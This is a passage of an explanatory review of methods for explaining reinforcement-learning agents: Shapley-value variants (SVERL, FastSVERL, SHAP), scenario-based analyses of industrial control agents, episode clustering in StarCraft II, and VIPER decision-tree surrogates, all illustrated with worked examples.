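The values for turning left are the same size with the opposite sign. Both agents turn right with certainty when they see the whole sign, so an onlooker could not tell them apart. Their explanations differ only because the agents would act differently with part of the sign hidden. Both explanations account only for the rise in probability from 0.5 to 1, because Shapley values always explain a decision relative to what the agent would do knowing nothing.

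The outcome is measured by the return, with a reward of −1 for each turn, 10 for reaching the destination, and no discounting. The expected return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, a left turn leads to the destination by a route of the same length, so the return is 8 whatever the agent sees, and both features get a Shapley value of 0. The arrow made agent A turn right but did not change the length of the journey.

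A wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map and ends the episode with a return of −1. A random choice there has an expected return of (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Agent A gets 9 if it sees the direction and 4 if it does not, so the direction has a Shapley value of 5 and the distance has a value of 0. Agent B needs only one of the two features, so each has a value of 2.5.

For the prediction, imagine an observer who estimates the return from the sign. An observer who knows nothing about the car's position expects the average of the two junctions, 8.5. Either feature on its own identifies the junction, so seeing "10 miles" lowers the estimate to 8 and seeing "2 miles" raises it to 9. Each feature is worth −0.25 at the first junction and 0.25 at the second. For agent B, the three explanations are:

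| Junction | Behaviour (turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: right, 10 miles | 0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| Second: left, 2 miles | 0.25 each | 2.5 each | 0.25 each |

### How would the agent act with features hidden?

The rules for agents A and B spell out what each does with a feature hidden, but a neural network comes with no such rules. Retraining the agent without the feature would produce a different agent with a different problem to solve. Feeding the network a special "missing" value does not help if it never met that value in training. Beechey and colleagues use an average instead:

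v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S agrees with the real state s on the features in C ]

The average weights each state by how often the agent visits it. If the agent knows only that the limit is 50, v(C) is the average probability of braking over all the moments when it drove in a 50 zone. The policy defined by these averages is closer to the original, in mean squared error, than any other policy that sees only the features in C. When the action is continuous, such as an acceleration, v(C) is the average of the expected action.

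For explanations of outcomes, the agent follows this reduced policy in the state under study and its normal policy everywhere else, so any change in return comes from hiding features in that state.

Under this definition, a feature can reduce the return. In one example, an agent starts on either of the two bottom squares of a small grid. A gap blocks the way north from the left square, so the agent moves east from there and north from every other square on its route. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return from the right square is 7.

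Now hide the coordinates while the agent is on the right square. Knowing neither, it follows its average habits and moves north with probability 6/7. Its occasional attempts to go east hit the edge and cost 1 each, which brings the return down to 6.83. Knowing x, it always moves north and gets 7. Knowing only y, it can tell that it is on the bottom row, where it moves east a third of the time, and the return falls to 6.5. The Shapley values are

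φ(x) = ½·[(7 − 6.83) + (7 − 6.5)] = 0.33

φ(y) = ½·[(6.5 − 6.83) + (7 − 7)] = −0.17

So y lowers the return because, on its own, it makes the wrong square more likely.

This definition makes every feature's behaviour value for a given action average exactly zero over all the states the agent visits. In the road sign example, each feature is worth 0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The average is also zero for predictions, but not for outcomes. A useful summary of behaviour therefore needs a narrower set of states, such as one operating scenario.

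### Why earlier uses of SHAP did not explain outcomes

Several researchers have applied SHAP to an agent's value function, which estimates its return. The resulting Shapley values don't measure how important each feature is for performance, because hiding a feature from the value function changes only the estimate. That estimate is still for an agent that sees every feature when it acts, and in SVERL's terms it is a prediction.

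Beechey and colleagues show the error in both directions. In a grid where the best move is always north, neither coordinate can affect the agent's performance. The return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above. On the bottom row, the y-coordinate still gets a Shapley value of −0.5 for the Q-value of moving north, because learning the row lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8.

The opposite error appears in noughts and crosses when a perfect agent plays a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the value function is 0 everywhere and all its Shapley values are 0. But when the opponent has two marks in a line, the agent loses if it doesn't block the line. The outcome values identify the two squares holding those marks.

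Other researchers applied SHAP to the policy, which does explain behaviour. But SHAP averages the policy's outputs, and these averages are meaningless if each output is the number of an action. If 0 means slower, 1 idle and 2 faster, for example, the average of "slower" and "faster" is "idle". Explaining the probability of each action avoids this problem.

Even a correct explanation of behaviour can mislead someone who cares about performance. In one grid, the x-coordinate contributed more than the y-coordinate to the probability of the best action, but both contributed equally to the return, because knowing x also made the worst action more likely. In the Taxi game from the previous section, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger lowered the return, because an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location tended to drive to the destination too soon.

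The three explanations can also have opposite signs in the same state. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent must find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. Beechey and colleagues found that this clue counts strongly in favour of the agent's next guess and its return, since it rules out half of the codes. But the clue lowers the return an observer would predict, because it leaves two possible codes, AB and BA, whereas a clue of zero would have left only BB.

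Interpreting these numbers takes care, even for their inventors. The 2023 paper reported that the taxi's y-coordinate mattered much more than its x-coordinate. It explained that an agent that knew only its column might be on the one square where it would try to pick up a passenger, and a wrong attempt carries a large penalty. In the 2025 paper, the researchers wrote that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. The explanation had still been plausible because it followed from one part of the Shapley sum and left out the other combinations of features.

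The researchers were more careful with an odd result in Minesweeper. Some unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome values, and the researchers guessed that seeing such a square made the agent more likely to open it. They then computed each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square. The contributions were positive, as they should be if the guess was right.

### Conditional or marginal values

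Beechey and colleagues use a conditional average, which draws the hidden features from states that match the known ones. SHAP uses a marginal average, which keeps the known values and draws the hidden ones from the whole dataset, as if the features were independent. The two averages agree when the features are independent, but in most environments the features depend on each other.

Suppose we want to explain agent A's rule, which reads only the arrow. The marginal average gives direction 0.5 and distance 0, which matches the rule. The conditional average gives each input 0.25. A distance of 10 miles occurs only with a right arrow, so knowing the distance is enough to predict the agent's action, and distance gets credit although the rule never uses it.

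For agent B, the marginal average has a different problem. It combines 10 miles with an arrow pointing left, a sign that does not exist in this environment. Agent B would go left based on the arrow and right based on the distance, and its rule does not cover this conflict. A neural network would still produce an output for such a state, but its training gives no reason to trust that output.

Robots are an example of this problem because their sensors measure parts that move together. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2022) compares marginal and causal Shapley values on a robot that moves a lever under a learned policy. Causal values use knowledge of which features influence which. The set C contains the features that someone sets by hand, and the remaining features respond according to those influences.

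A simplified lever with invented numbers shows how the three treatments differ. The gripper holds the lever, so both are low half of the time and both are high the other half. The policy pushes up when they are low and stops when they are high. At a moment when both are low, the probability of pushing is 1, against an average of 0.5. If the gripper moves the lever and not the other way round, the Shapley values are:

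| Treatment | Policy reads only the lever sensor | Policy reads only the gripper sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | gripper 0, lever 0.5 | gripper 0.5, lever 0 |
| Conditional | gripper 0.25, lever 0.25 | gripper 0.25, lever 0.25 |
| Causal | gripper 0.25, lever 0.25 | gripper 0.5, lever 0 |

The marginal values identify the sensor that the policy reads, but computing them means running the policy on a low gripper with a high lever, which cannot happen while the gripper holds on. The conditional values avoid impossible states but are the same for both policies. The causal values credit the gripper for moving the lever, and don't credit the lever for revealing the gripper's position. They require someone to specify the direction of cause and effect, and they can still involve impossible states, because intervening on the lever leaves the gripper free to be anywhere.

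Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional average. They argue that policies rarely ignore a feature completely, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. They also argue that a policy's output in an undefined state cannot be interpreted. Their preference is reasonable if the question is what information a decision depended on.

That argument is weaker if the question is whether the agent relies on the wrong input. Conditional behaviour values depend only on what the agent does in the states it visits. The driving agent that responds to the next limit and the one that brakes near any sign behave identically on their training routes, so their conditional values are the same. Their marginal values can differ, because computing them involves running the policy on input combinations that never occurred on those routes. A developer looking for such a fault probably needs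 marginal values despite their flaw, and should then run the agent on a real road where the limit rises.

### The cost, and learning the values instead

With n features, an exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ sets of features, and each v is an average over states. Eight features give 256 sets, the 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board give 65,536, and 36 features give about 69 billion. The Minesweeper board has roughly 175,000 states and was near the limit of what Beechey and colleagues could compute exactly.

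Sampling reduces the computation needed for one explanation, but it has to be repeated for every new state and every change in the policy. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which instead trains one neural network to approximate v and another to approximate the Shapley values.

The network for v receives a state in which a special value replaces the hidden features, and it learns to predict what the full policy does. It cannot always predict this correctly, because different states look the same once features are hidden. With both road-sign features hidden, the correct answer is 1 at one junction and 0 at the other. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.5, which is the conditional average used in the definition.

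The other network is trained on the same regression that the kernel method uses, but over many states at once. A correction then divides any remainder equally among the features so that efficiency holds, just as the regression subtracted 0.1 from each feature's value for the throttle.

Outcomes are harder to explain because each combination of state and hidden features defines a slightly different policy with its own expected return. FastSVERL trains one value network that takes the state under study and the set of known features as extra inputs. The training data can be new experience or experience the agent gathered earlier.

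In a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, small enough to compute exact values, the mean squared error of the approximations fell below 0.01 for the behaviour and outcome versions of v and for the outcome Shapley values. Errors accumulated, so a network that learned from another network's approximations was less accurate than one that learned from exact values. Reusing old experience for the outcomes was faster than collecting new experience. In a grid world with an adjustable number of dimensions, the training needed to reach a fixed error grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features.

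They then trained the behaviour networks on three much larger Mastermind games, with ten runs for each:

| Features | States (at least) | Training updates for v | Training updates for Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The training effort barely changed while the number of states grew more than six-thousandfold. This shows that the networks converge, but not that they converge to the exact values, which are infeasible to compute at this size. Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low error for the Shapley network means only that it matches the approximate v.

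In one of their examples, from the game with 36 features, the agent has made four guesses at a four-letter code and is about to try CCCB. The explanation gives the second, third and fourth guesses most of the influence and the first almost none. Beechey and Şimşek find this logical and call the first guess redundant.

The clues suggest that the first guess matters, despite its low score. The later three guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. The first guess, AACA, had one letter in the right place, which rules out CCBC. The low score may still be correct for this agent, because its later guesses depended on that first clue and may carry the same information, which would reduce the first guess's share. But the approximation may also be wrong, and nobody can tell which without exact values.

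### Explaining from old data and during training

An agent's developers cannot always collect fresh experience, and may have only a record from earlier versions of the agent. Those versions visited different states, so averages over the record describe the wrong agent. FastSVERL gives each recorded step a weight:

weight = (probability of the recorded action under the present policy) / (its probability under the policy that took it)

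If an old version of the agent chose an action with probability 0.2 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.8, the step counts four times. On the small Mastermind game, this weighting gave a smaller error than using the record unweighted, but fresh experience was still better. On a small grid, raw weights did worse than no weights, and weighting helped only after the researchers divided the weights in each batch by their sum. Weighting cannot make up for states that are missing from the record.

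The explanation networks can also learn alongside the agent. Beechey and Şimşek varied how many updates these networks received for each policy update. With one or two, the error of the explanations jumped whenever the agent's return rose sharply, because the explanations still described the previous policy. With ten or fifty, the error stayed fairly low throughout. Explanations produced during training are therefore least reliable just after a sudden improvement, unless the explanation networks get many more updates than the agent.

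A faster variant drops the network for v. Whenever training needs v, the variant draws one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. The noise from these single draws averages out during training. On the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time for behaviour explanations and matched the accuracy of training with exact values. It saved little time for outcome explanations, where most of the computation goes into estimating returns.

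All of these tests used discrete states, where many visited states share the same value of a feature. A car's speed is continuous, so two moments on the road almost never have the same speed, and there may be no matching state to draw. Beechey and Şimşek suggest training another network to model which states the agent visits, but they did not test this. Until someone tests it, the main options for an agent like the car are SHAP's marginal values and a rough estimate of the conditional average.

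## How does an input's influence change from one operating scenario to another?

Suppose an agent controls the window of a room and observes two features. The feature x is +1 when the air outside is colder than the room and −1 when it is warmer. The feature z is +1 when the room is too warm and −1 when it is too cold. The policy is

a = x · z

An action of +1 opens the window and −1 closes it. Cold outside air is a reason to open the window when the room is too hot and to close it when the room is too cold.

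Assume that all four combinations are equally likely. With both features hidden, the average action is 0. Revealing one feature leaves the average at 0, because the other is still as likely to be +1 as −1. Whichever feature comes second therefore accounts for the whole action, and averaging the two orders gives each feature half of it:

| Room | Outside air | Action | Shapley value of x | Shapley value of z |
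|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too warm (z = 1) | Colder (x = 1) | Open, +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Too cold (z = −1) | Colder (x = 1) | Close, −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Too warm (z = 1) | Warmer (x = −1) | Close, −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Too cold (z = −1) | Warmer (x = −1) | Open, +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

### What an average ranking hides

When the outside air is colder, x has a Shapley value of +0.5 in a warm room and −0.5 in a cold one. These values average 0, as they did for the next speed limit on a route with equal numbers of 50 and 100 zones. SHAP rankings usually average the absolute values instead, which gives 0.5 for both features but doesn't show that the direction changes.

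An input's average influence also depends on how often each scenario occurs. Suppose the distance to the next sign lowers a car's acceleration by 0.6 when a sign is near, which is 5% of the time, and has no effect otherwise. Its average influence is 0.03, so an input that shifts the acceleration by 0.05 at every moment would rank higher, even though the distance determines whether the car brakes in time.

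Attributions can also be close to zero for every feature. *ReShap* (2026) compares average SHAP values for Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with three different algorithms. One agent repeated a single action throughout its recorded run, and all its SHAP values were negligible. SHAP values explain departures from the agent's average behaviour, and this run had none. Scaling such values to fill a chart would rank the features by negligible differences.

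One remedy is to average the values within a scenario. For warm rooms alone, x = 1 has a value of +0.5 and x = −1 has a value of −0.5, so the direction of x's influence is clear. Another remedy is to recompute the values, filling in hidden features only from warm rooms. Because z is then always 1, revealing it adds nothing, so z gets 0 and x gets the whole action, +1 or −1. Values computed against all rooms explain the decision to open the window relative to the agent's general behaviour, while those computed against warm rooms explain it relative to what the agent usually does in a warm room. An operator who already knows that the room is too warm probably wants the comparison with warm rooms.

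### Plotting influence against a feature's value

A dependence plot can show that a feature's influence changes, even if no scenarios have been defined. It is a scatter plot with one dot for each recorded state, the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. In the window example, the dots at x = 1 form two groups, at +0.5 and −0.5. With SHAP's marginal values, a spread like this at a single feature value means that another feature changes the effect, apart from some sampling noise. Colouring the dots by z shows that z is that feature, because every dot at +0.5 has z = 1 and every dot at −0.5 has z = −1.

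*Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization* (Stobert, Lademann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar interaction in an agent that controls a simulated copy of a real cooling system at a metal-processing plant. Every two minutes the agent observes 36 features and sets 13 controls. Heat exchangers transfer heat from the production machines' water to a recooling circuit, where cooling towers release it into the outside air. Two electric chillers supply colder water to a separate circuit. The paper examines when the agent switched on one of these chillers.

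The temperature of the water returning from the machines had the largest average influence. High temperatures mostly made the agent less likely to start the chiller, even though hotter water suggests a greater need for cooling. The scatter plot showed that the effect depended on the temperature of the recooling water entering the heat exchanger. The influence was most negative when the machines' water was hot and the recooling water was cold, conditions in which heat passes easily between them and the towers can remove it with little energy. It was strongly positive when the machines' water was cool and the recooling water was warm. Stobert and colleagues concluded that the agent responds to the difference between the two temperatures and uses the chiller when that difference is too small.

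The agent cut energy costs by 29% compared with conventional control over its training year, and by 15.7% over a later year not used in training. The attributions cover only one hot September day from the training year. Electricity prices and the weather had little influence that day, and Stobert and colleagues describe this as a feature of the learned policy. One day is weak support for this, because prices might matter on a day when they swing sharply. The researchers plan to analyse several days and seasons.

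### Following a car along its route

A scatter plot also doesn't show the order of events. To show it, Liessner and colleagues recorded their car agent on a test route and plotted each feature against the distance travelled. They coloured each curve by the feature's SHAP value at each point, with red where the feature raised the action, blue where it lowered it and grey where it had almost no effect. The action runs from −1, the strongest braking available, to +1, the strongest acceleration.

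The full state has seven features: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. The agent receives information about upcoming limits only when they are within 150 metres.

Over the first 70 metres, the car's low speed pushed the acceleration up strongly, but this effect faded as the car approached the speed limit. At about 250 metres the limit rose to 33.3 m/s (120 km/h), and the current limit began to push the acceleration up. At about 300 metres, the distance to an upcoming lower limit accounted for most of the reduction in acceleration. Because of the previous acceleration input, a car that was already accelerating tended to continue. Liessner and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which penalises sudden changes in acceleration.

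They also broke down the decision at 270 metres, where the car was accelerating fully:

| Contribution | Value |
|---|---|
| Base rate (the action with all features unknown) | 0.08 |
| Speed, 21.7 m/s | −0.78 |
| Previous acceleration, 2.1 m/s² | +0.09 |
| Current limit, 33.3 m/s | +1.45 |
| The other four features together | about +0.16 |
| Action | 1.0 |

The speed counts heavily against accelerating, although the car is about 42 km/h below the limit. This is probably because SHAP compares each feature with its usual values, and 21.7 m/s is fairly fast for this route and would be a reason to ease off under a typical limit. The speed's contribution is misleading on its own, because what matters to a driver is the gap between speed and limit. Together, the two features add 0.67.

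Liessner and colleagues suggest using the diagram to look for contradictions with expert knowledge. They write that it would be a strong sign of misbehaviour if the agent accelerated more when its speed was already very high. The peaks of the speed curve would then be red. The test is simple and needs no access to the reward, but it can reveal this fault only if the car reaches such speeds on the test route, which an agent that keeps to the limits there may never do.

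The same problem affects one of their findings. The features for the limit after next were almost entirely grey, and the researchers judged them less important to the agent. But the route never had two changes of limit within 150 metres, so the distance to the limit after next stayed at its maximum of 150 metres, and the value of that limit was copied from the next one. The grey colour may therefore be due more to the route than to the agent. Testing the agent on a route with two signs 60 metres apart would show whether it uses this information.

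### Designed scenarios for a compressed-air system

In a sweep, researchers vary one feature over a range, hold the others fixed and record what the policy does. They can include conditions that no recorded run contains. In the window example, sweeping x from −1 to 1 raises the action when z is 1 and lowers it when z is −1. A sweep shows the agent's response directly, without Shapley values.

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) combined sweeps with gradients and SHAP in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. Their agent controls compressors that fill a storage tank with air for a tool factory. They trained it in a simulator fitted to about two weeks of measurements from the factory. The reward penalises electricity costs, excess pressure and switching the fixed-speed compressor on and off too often.

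The agent observes the tank pressure, a forecast of demand and the current level of each compressor. The researchers trained it in four configurations:

| Configuration | Compressors | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1C1F | One variable-speed | 1 step (5 seconds) |
| 3C1F | Two variable-speed, one fixed-speed | 1 step (5 seconds) |
| 3C3F | Two variable-speed, one fixed-speed | 3 steps (15 seconds) |
| 3C5F | Two variable-speed, one fixed-speed | 5 steps (25 seconds) |

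In the main sweep, Bezold and colleagues held the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At the lower pressures, the agent sensibly increased its output as demand rose. The increase was smooth with one compressor but came in jumps with three, which they read as the agent bringing in further machines. However, the system's upper limit is 8 bar, so four of the five pressures were at or above it, and the sweep mainly shows how the agent acts near or beyond the edge of normal operation.

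Waterfall charts, which show each input's contribution to a single decision, partly filled this gap. The researchers drew them for the nine combinations of minimum, nominal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% of demand. Pressure strongly raised the output when it was at its minimum and lowered the output when it was at its maximum. A low forecast lowered the output and a high one raised it.

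The push at low pressure is reassuring, but the published reward does not explain it, because the pressure penalty applies only above the reference pressure. Under that formula alone, the agent would do best by switching everything off and letting the tank empty. Something else in the training set-up must have discouraged this, and a developer would need to know what it was before relying on the agent in a new plant.

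The researchers also computed SHAP values over time in two sweeps, one in which demand rose and fell at constant pressure and one in which pressure followed a wave at constant demand. During the demand sweep, the forecast pushed the output up as demand rose and down when demand was low. During the pressure sweep, the pressure's contribution stayed positive. Their scatter plot showed large negative values at high pressure, so the two results agree only if the wave stayed in the lower part of the pressure range. The researchers scripted the inputs in both sweeps, so the agent's actions could not change the pressure. On a real system, running the compressors harder raises the pressure, which then changes the next decision.

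Bezold and colleagues tested the agent on demand recorded at the factory. On one representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, mainly by keeping the pressure lower. They left testing over many days to future work, so this result is little evidence of how the saving varies between scenarios.

### Where two rankings disagreed

To rank the inputs overall, the researchers averaged the sizes of the gradients over 800 random states. For SHAP, they used 120 test states and 1,024 random background states, which supply the values of hidden features. Both methods ranked pressure first in every configuration and usually ranked the first forecast value second. Later forecast values contributed little in the gradient ranking. The researchers conclude that the agent anticipates demand, but the forecast value it relies on most is only five seconds ahead, and present demand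 is not among its inputs, so the agent may mostly be using that value as an estimate of present demand.

In the 3C3F configuration, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked the forecast above all the compressor levels. A threshold could cause this disagreement. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 when a compressor's level passes 0.5, the gradient is 0 on both sides of the jump. If levels on either side are equally likely, the Shapley value is −0.5 below the jump and +0.5 above it. Bezold and colleagues suspect a threshold near 50% for the fixed-speed compressor in another configuration, but did not test whether one explains the disagreement here. With only 120 test states, the disagreement could also be partly due to chance.

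They then computed SHAP values for a 3C3F agent stopped after only five training iterations. Compressor 1's level was now the most influential input, ahead of both the pressure and the forecast. They concluded that attributions are informative only when the policy is reasonably good. That seems too strict, because an attribution can accurately describe a bad policy, and a developer would want to know that a compressor's level ranks above the pressure. A different reason for caution is that SHAP also ranked this input unexpectedly high in the finished 3C3F agent. This may be a coincidence, or the finished agent may have kept a dependence from early in training. Computing SHAP values at several points during training would help to distinguish these possibilities.

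### Random states and summed actions

The use of random states limits what the compressed-air rankings can show about different scenarios. Suppose one feature changes the output by 0.6 when the pressure is above the limit and has no effect otherwise, while another changes it by 0.1 in every state. If the pressure is above the limit in 30% of the random states, the average effects are 0.18 and 0.1, and the first feature ranks higher. If the real system is above the limit only 1% of the time, the averages are 0.006 and 0.1, and the second feature ranks higher.

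Random states can also combine values that never occur together, such as a forecast that jumps from no demand to full demand and back within fifteen seconds. Liessner and colleagues therefore used states from new simulated routes instead of random inputs. The policy network in the compressed-air study also has a memory component that carries information from earlier steps. This memory can affect the action, but Bezold and colleagues do not specify what it contained when they fed in separate states.

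The alternative is to weight states by how often the agent visits them, as Beechey and colleagues do. *BXRL* (2026) extends their outcome explanations by replacing the return with any numerical measure of behaviour. For example, a developer could measure how often a car follows another too closely and calculate how much each feature contributes to that. Each behaviour would then have its own feature ranking. Rare states would still get little weight, so checking what the agent does at dangerous pressures also requires a sweep.

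The other choice was to explain the sum of all the compressors' settings. By the linearity axiom, opposite effects on different compressors cancel in this sum. Suppose a high level on compressor 1 leads the agent to shift work from compressor 2 to compressor 3. If the level has a value of −0.4 for compressor 2 and +0.4 for compressor 3, its value for the total is 0. The total shows how much air the agent decides to produce, but not which compressors it uses.

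This weakens the finding that the compressor levels play a secondary role. The levels would be most useful for deciding which machine to run, and the penalty for frequent switching gives the agent a reason to use them for that. Bezold and colleagues suggest that the levels matter little because separate controllers carry out the agent's settings, but they call for a closer study. The cooling study computed values for each control separately and found that the states of other equipment were among the strongest influences on the chiller. The two systems differ, so this proves nothing about the compressors, but it suggests that the same analysis would be worthwhile for them.

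### Letting the agent's behaviour define the scenarios

A sweep covers only the scenarios that someone thought of. Another approach is to record many episodes, group those in which the agent behaved alike, and look for the conditions that the episodes in each group share. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) took this approach, and *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) developed it into a toolkit. The method computes several measures from the agent's networks at every step, each on a scale from −1 to 1. One of these, value, is the agent's estimate of its return, rescaled so that its lowest estimate across all episodes is −1 and its highest is 1.

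Confidence is high when the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions. With n available actions that have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

C = 1 − 2J, where J = −(1 / ln n) · Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

J is 1 when all actions are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For agents that output action probabilities, riskiness is

R = 2·(the highest probability − the second highest) − 1

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a confidence of 0.28 and a riskiness of 0.70. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a confidence of −0.98 and a riskiness of −0.80. The name "riskiness" is misleading, because the gap between probabilities measures how strongly the agent prefers one action, even when the choice matters little. The researchers wanted to find moments when a wrong action would have serious consequences, and they say that the gap between the best and worst Q-values is a better measure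 of this.

Other measures track how quickly the estimated return is changing and how much it differs from what the agent expected a step earlier. With suitable algorithms, the toolkit can also measure how random the environment is and how familiar a state is.

The main test was a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent commands a blue force and must destroy a command centre at the top of the map. It starts with infantry, either Marines or Marauders. Red units guard two side buildings, a Factory and a Starport. Capturing the Factory can bring tanks as reinforcements, and capturing the Starport can bring attack aircraft called Banshees. The red force has no anti-aircraft units at the command centre. Starting units, obstacles and enemies vary at random.

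Over 1,000 episodes the agent destroyed the centre in 36%, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%. To explain this mixed record, Sequeira and colleagues compared the sequences of measures from every pair of episodes, allowing for differences in timing, and grouped similar ones. A standard criterion favoured eight groups, but one contained a single episode, so they used seven. They then watched videos to describe each group:

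| What happened | Value | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack the centre or a side building and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Marauders capture a side building, gain tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Marines attack an open, unguarded centre, or die attacking a side building | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Marines gain tanks, then die attacking the other side building | −0.69 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
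| Marines capture the Starport and gain Banshees, which destroy the centre | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all the Marines die (three episodes) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Marines capture both side buildings, gain tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 | −0.17 |

The main split was between episodes that began with Marines and those that began with Marauders. Gaining Banshees was associated with a much higher estimated return, and gaining tanks with low confidence. Sequeira and colleagues concluded that the agent had not learned what to do with tanks. An operator can recognise this kind of condition during a game, but the overall success rate of 36% would not have revealed it. Riskiness added little because it was close to confidence in every group.

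The groups depend on the researchers' choices. In the 2023 study, Sequeira and Gervasio grouped 1,000 episodes of the game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to break bricks. Fourteen groups scored best on the criterion, but they chose five to better balance the number of groups against their sizes. One group held 70 episodes with exactly the same score and length, and another held 63. These look like repeats of the same play, so the 1,000 episodes contained far fewer than 1,000 different situations.

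Scenarios can also change within a single episode. Sequeira and Gervasio studied Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and computed the agent's confidence separately for each joint. The average over all joints and times was −0.8. Confidence for the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump, then fell to its lowest point in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. Combining the actions would have hidden this pattern, as with the compressors.

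### Which parts of the task change the measures?

Sequeira and colleagues then used SHAP to find what drove each measure in StarCraft II. The agent's input is a set of image-like layers, so they described each moment with 529 readable features, such as the distance to the command centre, the health of each force and the orders the agent had given. They fitted boosted decision trees to predict each measure from these features, and applied SHAP to the trees. The agent's estimated return was higher when it was closer to the centre while attacking it, when the blue force was healthy and when the red force was weak.

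In one episode, confidence in using the Banshees dropped suddenly around step 85. The replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the command centre while the ground units began to attack red Marauders, and the features with the largest SHAP values reflected this. The researchers attributed the drop to the aircraft having to help the ground units instead of attacking the centre alone, as they normally do.

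This explanation is weaker because SHAP described the trees rather than the policy. The trees can use features that accompany a change in confidence without causing it. Some features describe the agent's own orders, so "the Banshees stopped attacking the centre" may be part of the behaviour that needs explaining rather than its cause. The trees predicted most measures well, but the researchers split the data by individual steps. Neighbouring steps from one episode are nearly identical and could fall on both sides of the split, which makes the accuracy look better than it would be on new episodes. The researchers left two poorly predicted measures out of the SHAP analysis.

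Sequeira and colleagues suggest two fixes but tested neither. An operator could tell the ground units not to attack while aircraft are available, or a developer could change the reward and retrain the agent. An easy first check would be to replay the episode from just before step 85 with the ground units held back. If the explanation is right, the agent's confidence in the Banshees should then stay high.

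## Can a policy be summarised as simple rules for different situations?

The trees in the StarCraft II study predicted measures such as the agent's confidence. Researchers can also fit a tree to the agent's actions, making it a surrogate for the policy. The tree tests features in sequence, such as whether the speed is above 50 km/h. These tests divide the possible states into regions, and the tree assigns one action to each region.

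For the window agent of the previous section, a tree could first test whether the room is too warm and then whether the outside air is colder than the room. This gives four rules, one for each combination of answers. For example, when the outside air is colder, one rule opens the window if the room is too warm and another closes it if the room is not.

The change in direction was visible in this agent's Shapley values only after they were sorted by scenario. The tree shows it directly because each rule pairs a scenario with an action. However, the scenarios depend partly on how the program builds the tree. A tree that tests the outside temperature first describes the same policy, but its two main scenarios are cold days and hot days instead of warm rooms and cold rooms.

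### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

The simplest way to get a tree is to fit it to a record of the agent's states and actions. This often fails because small mistakes take the tree into states that the record does not contain. For example, if the tree brakes slightly too late, the car enters the 50 zone at 60 km/h. The original agent never did that, so the record has no example of what to do next.

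VIPER, a method by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoids this problem and started a line of work on tree surrogates. It needs the original policy, its Q-values and an environment to run in. It works as follows:

1. Run the original policy for several episodes and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action that the original policy takes there.
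3. Give each state the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the loss from taking the worst action there instead of following the original policy.
4. Draw a new training set in which each state appears in proportion to its weight, and fit a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
5. Run this tree in the environment, label the states it visits with the original policy's actions, add them to all the earlier ones and return to step 3.
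6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Running the learner and labelling the states it visits with the original policy's actions comes from DAgger, an earlier method by Ross and colleagues, but the weights are new. If the original policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the weight equals the gap that Amir and Amir used to choose states for a summary.

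Suppose a record holds 100 moments of driving, with these invented weights for the first two situations and the gap of 4.46 from the first section for the third:

| Situation | Moments | Right action | Weight of each moment | Share of the new training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 80 | Hold | 0.2 | 36% |
| Distant lorry ahead | 15 | Brake | 0.4 | 14% |
| Two seconds before a 50 zone | 5 | Brake | 4.46 | 50% |

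A tree with only one test can check for the lorry or for the sign. Checking for the lorry gives the right action at 95 of the 100 moments, and checking for the sign at 85. Without weights, the program would therefore choose the lorry test, and the resulting tree would drive past every sign too fast. In the new training set, the lorry tree is wrong 50% of the time and the sign tree 14% of the time, so VIPER chooses the sign test.

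For agents that output action probabilities and have no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead. Like the "riskiness" measure in the StarCraft study, these values may not reflect how serious a mistake would be.

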